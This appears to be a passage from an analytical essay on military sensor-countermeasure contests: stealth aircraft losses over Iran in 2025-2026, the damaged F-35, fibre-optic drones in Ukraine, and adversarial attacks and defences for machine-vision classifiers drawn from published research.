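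The American raid of 22 June, Operation Midnight Hammer, was a purer stealth mission. Seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen very large bombs on two nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that Iran's missile systems appeared not to have detected the force and that he knew of no shots at it on the way in. He also said that more than 125 aircraft, including dozens of tankers, had taken part, and that fighters had fired weapons ahead of the bombers to suppress any batteries on the route. The Aviationist's *F-35s Paved the Way for Strike Package During Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025) describes one American squadron that did this job after spending the spring attacking air defences and other military targets in Yemen.

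The bombers had so much support that it is impossible to say how much of their safety came from their shape. The sample is also tiny. Even if each of the seven aircraft had a 35 percent chance of being shot down, all seven would return 5 percent of the time. Nobody believes the risk was that high, but that belief rests on physics and what is known about Iran's defences, and the raid itself adds little evidence for it.

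### The war that began on 28 February 2026

The longest test so far is Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that the United States began in coordination with Israel. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a Defense Department report to Congress, estimates that the campaign had cost $33.4 billion by 29 June, including $22.3 billion for munitions and $3.7 billion for equipment losses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 aircraft reported lost or damaged since the war began.

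The 81 are a very mixed group:

| What happened | Aircraft | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit or lost in flight over or near Iran | One each of F-15E, A-10, F-35A, HH-60W helicopter and AH-64 helicopter | 5 |
| Damaged on the ground | Eight F-15s, one A-10, five KC-135 tankers, one E-3 radar aircraft | 15 |
| Friendly fire or deliberate destruction | Three F-15Es, two MC-130Js, four AH-6 helicopters | 9 |
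| Other incidents and crashes | Two KC-135 tankers, one MH-60 helicopter | 3 |
| Uncrewed aircraft, from all causes | 45 MQ-9s, three MQ-1s, one MQ-4C | 49 |

Only the five in the first row provide much evidence of how crewed aircraft fared against Iran's air defences. A stealth aircraft parked on an airfield is as easy to hit as any other.

Calculating a loss rate also requires a sortie count, and the published counts differ widely. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, cites the inspector general's document for a count of nearly 36,000 American combat sorties in the main phase, up to early April. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury*, an article for Defence Industry Europe, gives the White House figure of over 10,200 air sorties in 38 days. *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) gives more than 13,000. The largest count may include tankers, patrols and other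 support flights that the smaller ones leave out, but none of these accounts explains the gap.

The gap matters less for a rough estimate. The United States lost only two crewed jets over Iran or to Iranian fire in the air in that period, the F-15E and the A-10. That is a loss rate of 0.006 percent if the total was 36,000 sorties, or 0.02 percent if it was 10,200. Even the higher rate is a hundredth of the rate that American and Israeli crews faced in 1972 and 1973.

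The sorties cover every type of aircraft, however, and most American combat aircraft are not stealthy. They also took place while other forces were destroying Iran's defences. In April, Caine said American and allied forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defences, after strikes on 1,500 sites, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). Attackers' own estimates of such damage have often been too high, but even half that damage would have made Iran much safer for any aircraft to fly over.

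Iran's remaining air defences could still shoot down aircraft. By August, unnamed officials were telling reporters that the United States had lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones, and in September Iran shot down at least two smaller MQ-1s. The Reaper losses show what these defences could do to slow aircraft without stealth, but the comparison is imperfect because a Reaper circles for hours at a few hundred kilometres an hour and commanders send it where they would not risk a crew. The F-15E was fast and had a crew, and Iran lost its chance to shoot down nearly all the others.

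### The F-35 that was hit

On 19 March, the twentieth day of the war, an American F-35A made an emergency landing after a combat mission over Iran. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said the aircraft and its pilot had landed safely. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that their air defences had hit the aircraft over central Iran and that it had very probably crashed.

The Guards did hit the F-35, but their claim that it crashed appears to be wrong. ABNA24's *Pentagon Watchdog Confirms F-35 Damaged by ‘Enemy Fire’ Over Iran* reports that the inspector general has now attributed the damage to "enemy fire", the first official confirmation. ABNA24 is an Iranian outlet with a strong motive to play up the story, but two other sources support it on this point. Khaama Press also found an F-35A in the inspector general's list of damaged and destroyed aircraft, and the Congressional Research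 Service lists one damaged by Iranian ground fire, though its entry still relies on a news article from the day of the incident. Neither the Congressional Research Service entry nor the press accounts of the inspector general's findings identify the weapon or explain how its crew found the aircraft.

Many analysts think that the Iranians used infrared, either to track the aircraft or to guide the missile. Their evidence includes a video that the Guards released within hours. According to The Aviationist (2026), the video shows a surface-to-air missile hitting the aircraft, apparently on its left side, and the last frame shows engine heat and perhaps leaking fluid. The site could not confirm that the video was authentic.

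If it is, an Iranian infrared camera was following the F-35 at the moment of impact. That would be good evidence that the camera could see the aircraft at that distance. It would not reveal what had pointed the camera at the aircraft, which could have been a radar, a listening station or an observer who heard the engine. It also would not settle how the missile steered, since some air-defence systems follow the target with a camera and send the missile its commands by radio.

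Such weapons were already a known danger. TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* repeats the site's warning from before the incident that mobile launchers can hide almost anywhere and survive long after the fixed sites are gone. According to that warning, launchers with infrared or optical guidance give the crews of American fourth-generation fighters, such as the F-15, no warning unless they happen to see the launch. But the F-35 has six infrared cameras that watch for missiles, so its pilot may have had some warning and used it.

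Infrared is probably the best guess, because it fits the video and shaping an aircraft against radar does not cool its engine. But a short-range radar could also have tracked an F-35 that flew close enough, as a Serbian battery's radar tracked an F-117 in 1999. An infrared hit would mean that the defender had got around the aircraft's low radar cross section with another kind of sensor, while a radar hit would mean only that the aircraft had come too close to a type of radar that its designers had planned for.

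The aircraft also survived, perhaps because the missile exploded at a distance or carried a small warhead, or perhaps by luck. As of 5 October, the Congressional Research Service listed no other F-35 as lost or damaged.

### Chinese radars that promise to see stealth

Chinese companies sell metre-wave radars as a defence against stealth aircraft. Venezuela had bought one such type, the JY-27, before American forces raided Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured President Nicolás Maduro. The raid involved more than 150 aircraft, including F-35s and F-22s, and the Venezuelans shot down none of them.

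This result has several possible explanations. One is that the radars do not work, which some commentators took the result to prove. But the Americans also attacked Venezuelan air defences as the helicopters approached, and used electronic and cyber attacks, and it is unclear how many of the radars were working beforehand. A metre-wave radar might have detected the aircraft and still made no difference, because it cannot guide a missile by itself and the batteries that needed its warning were under attack.

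The Congressional Research Service's list does not link any Iranian hit to a particular radar, Chinese or otherwise. The Serbian P-18 therefore remains the best-documented case of a metre-wave radar helping to bring down a stealth aircraft, and it needed a second radar and a predictable target.

### Taking stealth out of the total

To isolate the effect of stealth, one would compare stealthy and conventional aircraft that flew the same missions against the same defences with the same support, but no air force uses its aircraft that way. Commanders send stealth aircraft to the most dangerous places and in the first hours, when the defences are intact, which raises their loss rate above what it would be on an average mission. Flying them at night on carefully planned routes lowers it.

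Comparing the losses of stealth and conventional aircraft also understates what stealth contributed, because conventional aircraft were safer partly as a result of stealth attacks. In 1991 the F-117s bombed the headquarters and communications that held Iraq's air defences together, and in 2025 the F-35s attacked missile batteries before other aircraft arrived. However, Israel's victory over the Syrian batteries in 1982 shows that an air force could get a similar result without stealth.

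Even the simple comparison is impossible for 2026, because the totals do not separate F-35 sorties from the rest. One damaged aircraft in 500 sorties would be ten times the damage rate of one in 5,000. The bombers are a little better documented. Shafaq News reports 62 strategic bomber sorties by early April, and no bomber appears among the 81 aircraft lost or damaged. But not every American bomber is stealthy, and 62 sorties without a loss are compatible with a loss risk of almost 5 percent per sortie.

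Two Air Force officers drew firmer conclusions at a conference in September, saying that the F-35 had proved survivable and unexpectedly versatile over Iran, according to Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026). Most of the details they gave were about maintenance, such as a 45-minute turnaround between flights for an aircraft that needs only fuel and weapons. Three months earlier, Congress's auditors had reported that the readiness rate of the whole F-35 fleet had fallen to 25 percent, which limits how many of the aircraft can fly in a raid, however small their radar echo.

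The most useful evidence would be the defenders' records of how often a radar detected a stealth aircraft, how long it held the track and whether a battery fired. For one night in 1999, there are at least the radar operators' recollections. Iran has published a video and claimed a crash.

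## Did these shifts end the cycle or slow it down?

Stealth took aircraft out of the contest between jammer power and radar power. Infrared sensing may have done something similar for defenders, but multistatic radar so far has not. A change counts as an exit only if the rival can't recover by adjusting its equipment, has to field a different kind of system, and faces a disadvantage that outlasts an ordinary round of the cycle.

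### Three verdicts

Stealth counts as a way out of the contest over power. It meets the first condition almost everywhere, because a defender cannot realistically win back the lost detection range with more power. In 1999 a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 with old equipment and good tactics, but it could not do so regularly. Stealth fits the second condition less neatly, because shaping works least well against metre-wave radars, which are older than stealth. But these radars cannot guide a missile by themselves, so the defender still needs infrared sensors or a network that it did not have before. Stealth's advantage has lasted since at least 1991.

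For passive sensing, the answer depends on what the sensor detects. Locating an aircraft by its transmissions does not meet the first condition, because the crew can adjust by switching the transmitters off, even if that may be a serious handicap. Microphones probably don't meet it either, since a drone can fly higher. Infrared sensing meets the first two conditions against conventional fighters, because hiding much of their heat would require new aircraft. Whether this advantage will last is unproven. An infrared sensor may have found the F-35 that Iran damaged in March 2026, but no published evidence settles which sensor did.

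Multistatic radar does not end the jamming contest, because an attacker can use the kinds of weapons it already has to bomb a small set of transmitters or jam the satellite signals the radar borrows. Hidden receivers are a real gain, but no multistatic network is publicly known to have guided a missile to a stealth aircraft in combat.

### How long the replies took

| Change | Counted from | Rival's reply | Delay |
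| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chaff | July 1943 | German fighters change tactics | Weeks |
| Chaff | July 1943 | Germany drops its own over Britain, October 1943 | Under three months |
| H2S bombing radar | January 1943 | German receiver that homes on it, September 1943 | Eight months |
| SA-2 missile | July 1965, when it first brought down an American aircraft over North Vietnam | Jamming pods become common on American fighter-bombers | About eighteen months |
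| F-117 | January 1991, its first serious test | Serbian battery shoots one down, March 1999 | Eight years |
| F-117 | In service 1983 | China's J-20 stealth fighter enters service, 2017 | 34 years |

Some of these replies defeat the other side's equipment, and some copy it. Owning a stealth fighter, the J-20, does not help China find American stealth aircraft. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) similarly argue that a countermeasure can cancel a rival's advantage, but a country that wants the capability for itself has to build it. The Germans countered and copied chaff within three months, while countering and copying stealth each took years.

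The figure of 34 years depends on starting the count while the F-117 was still secret. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon released no photograph of it until 1988, and that one was deliberately misleading. China took 26 years if the count starts with the Gulf War, and twelve if it starts when the F-22 entered service in 2005. Twelve years is not long for a modern fighter, since the F-22 itself took more than twenty from requirement to service.

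The wartime replies also came from countries under attack, while China had no war to hurry it. Wartime urgency therefore explains some of the difference between months and decades. The defenders' failure to counter stealth is harder to explain by a lack of urgency. The United States revealed stealth in 1980, and 46 years later no air-defence network has publicly shown that it can routinely find and shoot down stealth aircraft, although several countries have had good reason to want that ability.

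### Why stealth was hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli think that modern weapons have become too complex to copy quickly. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each one can interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs among n components is

n(n − 1) / 2

which comes to about 125,000 for 500 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most of those pairs never affect each other, and this is growth with the square of n rather than the "exponential" growth that Gilli and Gilli describe. But engineers still have to find the pairs that matter, and usually do so by building and testing.

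Stealth makes this worse, because small faults matter more on an aircraft that reflects very little radar energy. If a badly fitted panel adds 0.05 square metres of radar cross section to the conventional fighter in the earlier worked example, which has 5 square metres, the detection range increases by a quarter of one percent. On the low-observable aircraft, with 0.005 square metres, the same panel multiplies the cross section by eleven and increases the detection range from 36 kilometres to 65. Gilli and Gilli cite a case in which three screws that stuck out less than an eighth of an inch from the surface were enough to spoil an aircraft's stealth.

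Improving one property of an aircraft can also worsen another. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli recall that Lockheed's engineers added radar-absorbing material to a U-2 spy plane. The material spoiled its aerodynamics, and the pilot died in the first test. Stealthy shapes tend to fly badly, so they depend on sensors and flight-control software that anyone copying them also has to develop.

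A country that steals a weapon's drawings still needs the laboratories, test ranges, machine tools and trained people to build a working weapon from them. Gilli and Gilli call this absorptive capacity. The Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but then found that its own milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Much of the rest of what a country needs is tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer may know that one version of a part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why.

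Wreckage has apparently been of limited use for the same reason. Serbia probably passed pieces of the F-117 to Russia and China, and in 2011 Iran recovered an American RQ-170 stealth drone with its fuselage fairly intact. John Clark, a Lockheed executive who used to run the Skunk Works, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that reproducing a coating might take decades even with a sample, though Lockheed has an interest in saying so. He also said the company had moved on from the F-117's materials by 1999, so an exact copy would have been out of date.

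The political scientist Robert Farley objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and intellectual property law also slow the spread of weapons, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. The arms trade matters here because stealth has spread much faster by sale than by imitation. More than a dozen countries fly the F-35 because the United States sold it to them. Farley also pointed out that China, though behind the United States, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied that being second may be worth little in a contest between stealth and detection, because a small flaw can give the aircraft away.

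That reply is reasonable for a duel between fighters, but it proves less about a war. A somewhat less stealthy aircraft can still be very useful against older radars, or in large numbers. By 2025 most outside estimates put the number of J-20s well above the 187 operational F-22s that the US Air Force bought. This makes Gilli and Gilli's conclusion less comforting for Washington but does not refute it, since they were writing about matching the F-22's performance.

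They quote Michael Horowitz, one of two scholars who answered them in *Correspondence* (2019), as warning that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". His warning applies poorly to stealth coatings, which have few civilian uses, but much better to cheap drones.

### What the exit cost

The B-2 programme cost roughly two billion dollars per aircraft in late-1990s prices. Much of that was development, which would have cost about the same for a hundred bombers as for 21. According to Clark and Gunzinger, the Pentagon stopped at 21 B-2s and 187 operational F-22s because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Stealth made each aircraft expensive, but the end of the Cold War did much to keep the fleets small, which raised the cost per aircraft further.

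The B-2 fleet is too small to absorb losses, since each aircraft is nearly 5 percent of the force. At the 2 percent loss rate of 1972, the fleet would lose five or six aircraft over fifteen missions flown by every available bomber, and there is no production line to replace them.

The F-117 needed a lot of upkeep. Clark of Lockheed says that by the time of the F-22, stealth was no longer among the top five causes of maintenance cost. He may be right about the materials, but Lockheed sells the aircraft. Secrecy also made the F-117 harder to operate. For years its crews flew only at night from a remote base in Nevada, where an airliner brought them every Sunday and took them home on Friday.

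Stealth cost the defender money as well. David Goldfein, a former Air Force chief of staff, says the Soviet Union nearly spent itself "into obscurity" trying to counter it. He gives no figures, and the Soviet economy had many other problems.

An air force can renew an aircraft's coatings and software, but it can't do much about the shape, which its designers chose to suit the radars of their own time. Sensors meanwhile get better every year. This sounds worse than it is, at least for ordinary radar. Suppose that the weakest echo a radar can detect falls by enough to improve its sensitivity by 10 percent a year for thirty years:

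1.1³⁰ ≈ 17

17^(1/4) ≈ 2

The radar becomes seventeen times as sensitive, but its detection range against the stealth aircraft only doubles, from 36 kilometres to about 73 in the worked example. Even before the improvement, it would have detected a conventional aircraft at 200 kilometres. Range grows only with the fourth root of sensitivity, so the defender struggles to recover lost range and the stealth design stays useful for longer. A sensor that works on a different principle is more dangerous to an old design, because shaping may do nothing against it.

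### An exit, or a better exchange rate

Clark and Gunzinger write that the Pentagon used stealth to break out of the contest between active sensors and countermeasures. One can also argue that it stayed in the contest but gained an advantage, because the defender now needed more effort to cancel each unit of the attacker's effort. The equation for self-protection jamming supports this second view well, since dividing an aircraft's radar cross section by a thousand has the same effect in it as multiplying the jammer's power by a thousand. For burn-through, a stealth aircraft is therefore equivalent to a conventional aircraft with a much more powerful jammer. Clark of Lockheed concedes that burn-through still applies, and that an enemy can concentrate enough sensors in some places to keep stealth aircraft out, though he expects those places to stay fairly small.

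However, the equation doesn't account for the fact that jamming gives a missile a signal to home on, whereas stealth removes the echo it would otherwise follow. Stealth also works with the jammer off, when the defender may not know that a raid has begun. More jammer power can't do that, so the equivalence holds only once the aircraft has started jamming. This seems enough reason to say that stealth left the jamming contest, even if stealth aircraft sometimes jam for a little extra protection.

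The contest seems to have continued after these shifts. Defenders turned to detecting heat, using long-wavelength radar and picking up radar energy scattered to the side. Clark and Gunzinger themselves want the United States to reduce the infrared and visible signatures of its aircraft, as it once reduced their radar signatures. Rob McHenry, the deputy director of DARPA, suggested in 2025 that new kinds of sensing and artificial intelligence would eventually end the stealth era. But Mark Lewis, the former Pentagon research director, expects stealth designers to keep up for quite some time.

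Both descriptions are right, but they apply to different contests. Stealth removed most of the benefit of building more powerful conventional radars, and both sides still competed over whether any sensor could find the aircraft.

### Drones on a thread of glass

Small attack drones in Ukraine provide an example of a way out of the jamming contest that worked more completely than stealth but gave its inventors a much shorter lead. Most of these drones send video to a pilot and receive commands by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out the commands, and the drone crashes or misses. Both sides changed frequencies and built jammers to cover the other's new ones, much as radar engineers had done eighty years earlier.

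A fibre-optic drone exchanges video and commands with its pilot as light along a glass fibre. The drone carries the spool, so the fibre pays out behind it and lies where it falls instead of being dragged. Jammers have no radio link to disrupt, however powerful they are, and receivers that warn troops of a drone's radio signal detect nothing. The pilot also keeps a clear picture when the drone is behind a hill or inside a building, where a radio link would often fail.

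Anti-tank missiles have trailed guidance wires since the 1950s. Telecommunications companies have since made long, thin fibre cheap, and Russian units began using fibre-optic drones in early 2024.

Weight limits their range. A standard fibre with its coating is a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs about 65 grams a kilometre:

| Range | Weight of fibre, without the spool |
| --- | --- |
| 10 km | 0.65 kg |
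| 20 km | 1.3 kg |
| 40 km | 2.6 kg |

A common size of attack drone lifts perhaps three kilograms, so a 20-kilometre fibre takes up nearly half the weight available for explosive. Signal loss is much less of a problem, since around 40 percent of the light still gets through at that distance. Early versions reached about 10 kilometres. By 2025 ranges of 20 kilometres were common, and makers were offering 40 or more on larger drones. The fibre also costs money, slows the drone and can snag or break. Radio drones seem to have remained more common through 2025, with crews saving the fibre for places where jamming was heavy or the target was valuable enough to justify it.

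In early 2025 Russian crews used these drones against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops around Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region. Jammers on the trucks did not stop them. Ukraine lost the town in March, but Russia also attacked it with a large ground force, so the loss can't be attributed to the drones alone.

Both armies responded to fibre-optic drones with physical defences. They hung nets over supply roads, and in early 2025 Russian troops covered about two kilometres of road near Bakhmut. Soldiers carried shotguns, crews sent up other drones to ram the attackers, and some units strung out wire to cut the fibres. A fibre on the ground glints in the right light, and soldiers may be able to follow it back to the pilot. None of these methods is a better jammer, so fibre-optic drones meet the first two conditions for an exit. They also meet the third, because jamming still does not work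 against the link more than two years later.

But Ukraine was flying fibre-optic drones of its own within about a year. The parts were commercial and anyone could see how they fitted together, which is close to what Horowitz feared and the opposite of what Gilli and Gilli found with stealth fighters. Russia's drones could still avoid jamming after Russia had lost its lead over Ukraine. Stealth provided both a way out of the jamming contest and a lead over rivals for decades, because the aircraft was so hard to copy.

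### What the exits had in common

Stealth and the fibre-optic drone both removed all or most of the signal that the other side had been working on. Jammer crews attack the radio signal at the drone's receiver, and a fibre-optic drone has no such receiver. Radar designers had spent decades amplifying the echo, and stealth left them very little to amplify. Infrared sensing helps the defender in a similar way, because it does not use the radar echo that the jammer was built to hide.

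A defender can also make the attacker change several things at once. Against centimetre-wave radar alone, an aircraft needs the right shape. If the defender adds metre-wave radar, the aircraft should also be large and have few small parts. Against infrared sensors it needs cool, hidden engines and a moderate speed, and against listening stations it must not transmit. These requirements conflict with speed, low price and the crew's need to search for targets. The B-2 meets most of them, but it is slow and very expensive, and the United States bought only 21. The evidence for this argument is weaker than for the one about removing a quantity, because no network of this kind has yet beaten stealth aircraft regularly in war.

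Some drones escape jamming another way, by using onboard machine vision. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software then compares successive camera images and steers to keep the target in the middle. If a jammer cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, where jamming is usually strongest, the drone carries on without it. This method also needs no spool. But the drone now steers by the target's appearance, which the people under attack can change with smoke, paint or a dummy vehicle.

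## Is machine perception in a race the defender cannot win?

In research on deceiving machine vision, the attacker is whoever alters the input and the defender is whoever relies on the model, even if the model is guiding a weapon. Attackers have won most rounds in the laboratory. The claim that the defender can never win is much stronger, because it has to hold for every possible model, and on the battlefield as well as in the laboratory.

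### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so each picture is 3,072 numbers. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, typically replaces negative sums with zero, and passes the results to another layer that does the same with other weights. The last layer gives a score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. A training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network labels most of a large set of example pictures correctly, so no engineer has to write down what a truck looks like. An object detector works in much the same way but also marks where each object is.

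The same kind of network can label radar images. A synthetic aperture radar moves past a scene and combines the echoes it records into one sharp greyscale image, which takes a trained analyst to read. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, note that networks have correctly labelled more than 99 percent of images from a public dataset of ten types of military vehicle.

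An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a learned model misreads it. Very small changes can be enough, because the network adds up so many numbers. Suppose that a score is simply a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each value by 8/255 of its full range, or about 3 percent. Random changes of that size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.02. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one:

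3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

That is 55 times the random shift, yet a person would hardly notice it in the picture. Real networks are more complex, but many behave similarly when the input changes only slightly. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each value would affect the network's error, and moves every value in the direction that increases that error.

### Pixels, patches and decoys

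Changing every pixel by 3 percent requires access to the data between the camera and the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that an opponent who has broken that far into the network could do more destructive things. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), ordinary cyber attacks on the AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for someone with that access.

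Most opponents can only change the scene. A physical patch is a printed pattern that the attacker puts on or near an object. It covers a small part of the picture but can change that part completely, so it doesn't have to be subtle. It must still work after the printer alters its colours, and in whatever light and from whatever angle the camera sees it. A paint scheme applies the same idea to a whole vehicle. A decoy is meant to make the model report something that isn't there, rather than hide a real object, and a good one fools people too.

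### The worst case

The defender wants weights that keep the error small even after the attacker has made the most harmful change allowed:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

- θ stands for all the weights of the network f.
- x is a picture and y its correct label. The average runs over many such pairs.
- δ is the change that the attacker makes, and S is the set of changes that the rules allow. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, no value may move by more than 8/255.
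- L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the pictures the network still labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, stress that this count gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist.

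Many defences failed because their inventors had not looked hard enough for a better attack. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied mainly on making the gradient useless, for example by adding a step that has no gradient or by adding randomness. The three researchers replaced such a step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. By 2020 researchers knew that they had to test against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Florian Tramèr and three colleagues then got around all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, although most of the inventors had tried to test against such an attacker.

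These rounds of measure and countermeasure were very quick because the attackers only had to write new software. The attackers also had the advantage of designing their attacks after seeing the finished defence.

Adversarial training held up better. During training, a program alters the pictures to fool the network and teaches the network to label the altered versions correctly. This directly pursues the worst-case aim above, but each training step requires about nine times as much computation when the attack uses ten steps, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

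### The scores, and what they cost

The main public scoreboard, RobustBench, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares its models with ordinary ones that nobody trained to resist attack:

| Test set and largest change per value | Most robust model, attacked pictures | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
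| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds, larger pictures), 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The losses in the last column are somewhat too high, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared models of exactly the same design, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

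Whether the robust model is the better choice depends on how often the opponent attacks. An ordinary model may get every attacked picture wrong, as one tested by Salvatore and colleagues did. In that case, based on the ImageNet figures in the table, the robust model gets more pictures right overall only if the opponent alters more than about 16 percent of them. Below that rate, the robust model could still be worth having if the opponent alters the few pictures that matter most.

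The scores also cover only one narrow kind of change to an image. *Auto-ART* (2026), which attacked ten models from the CIFAR-10 scoreboard, reports that measuring the size of a change in several ways reveals failures that a single measure misses.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger models and more data would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted the loss on attacked pictures to a formula:

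L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays the same. The fitted formula gives a ceiling of about 90 percent for CIFAR-10. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics chips then available. The researchers' best model, which used what they had learned about efficient training, reached 73.7 percent.

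They then checked the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled this model and found that many no longer showed what the label said. Some had become unrecognisable and others looked like a different animal. Three people got about 64 percent of these pictures right. Assuming they would have got all the remaining pictures right, their overall score would be 90.5 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. But all three belonged to the research team, and the formula extends the trend to nearly a billion times the computing that the best model used, so the match may be a coincidence. When the researchers removed the 727 pictures they judged invalid, their model's score rose to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent. The standard test therefore understates defenders' performance, but removing the invalid pictures hardly changes the gap between people and the model.

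Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel's leader on CIFAR-10 is only 1.6 points ahead of Bartoldson and colleagues' model, and no model on the scoreboard is newer than 2024, perhaps partly because researchers have lost interest in the test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models. Ten times as much training data cut the success rate of attacks by only 3.2 percent on average, while ten times the model size cut it by 13.4 percent.

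### Theorems, guarantees and human eyes

Several theorems seem to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Treat each CIFAR-10 picture as a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1, and take any region that fills at least half the cube. The share of the cube that lies further than a distance ε from that region is at most

exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

At ε = 2 this is less than one in three million, although two random points in the cube are typically about 23 apart. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Ali Shafahi and colleagues used this fact to show that if a classifier gives some label to less than half the cube, nearly every point with that label is close to a point with another label, however good the classifier is.

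But the theorem is about points spread through the cube, and real pictures occupy very little of it. If the pictures of one class are spread evenly over a fraction 1/U of the cube, the limit above is multiplied by U. If real pictures of cats kept each of the 3,072 values to half its range, they would fill 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about changes smaller than about 26, which is more than the distance between two random points. Real pictures are much more restricted than that. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that pictures of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways. Other impossibility results make different assumptions, such as that a smooth generator with many independent inputs produced the pictures. None of them proves that a good classifier for photographs of tanks cannot exist.

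Certified defences provide proof in the other direction. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the label that wins most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner cannot change as long as the total alteration is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of copies that give the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. The proof holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Their ImageNet model guaranteed correct labels for 49 percent of pictures at R = 0.5, and by 2022 other researchers had raised this to 71 percent.

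A change of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by only a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. Turning a black square 50 pixels wide to white is a change of 87, so patches need a different kind of guarantee. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, covers different parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the label changes. It guaranteed the right label for 62 percent of ImageNet pictures, assuming the attacker uses one square patch no larger than 2 percent of the picture. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an opponent who repaints a whole vehicle.

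Human vision is the best reason to think that models could do much better. Salvatore and colleagues studied all the pictures that a network confidently gives a particular label. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these pictures vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, and most look like random noise to a person. For the most robust networks, the figure is about 250, while for real pictures it is about 10 by the same measure. Smaller figures correlated with greater robustness across 18 networks, but robust training might cause both.

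Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched the human choices about half the time. The average had to be 50 percent, because exactly one model in each pair agreed with the person's choice. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent agreement between people.

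So people use something that today's robust models lack. But people have also faced an easier test, because attackers can't calculate a gradient through a human brain, and some altered images still fool people.

### Patches in the open air

RAND researchers ran the best-known test of the opposing case. They first measured how much an attacker needs to know about a network to fool it. A small network correctly classified 73 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 8 percent of those altered by an attacker who knew everything about it. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute network to practise on, still reduced its accuracy to 18 percent. Secrecy therefore helped only a little, at least for a small, undefended network.

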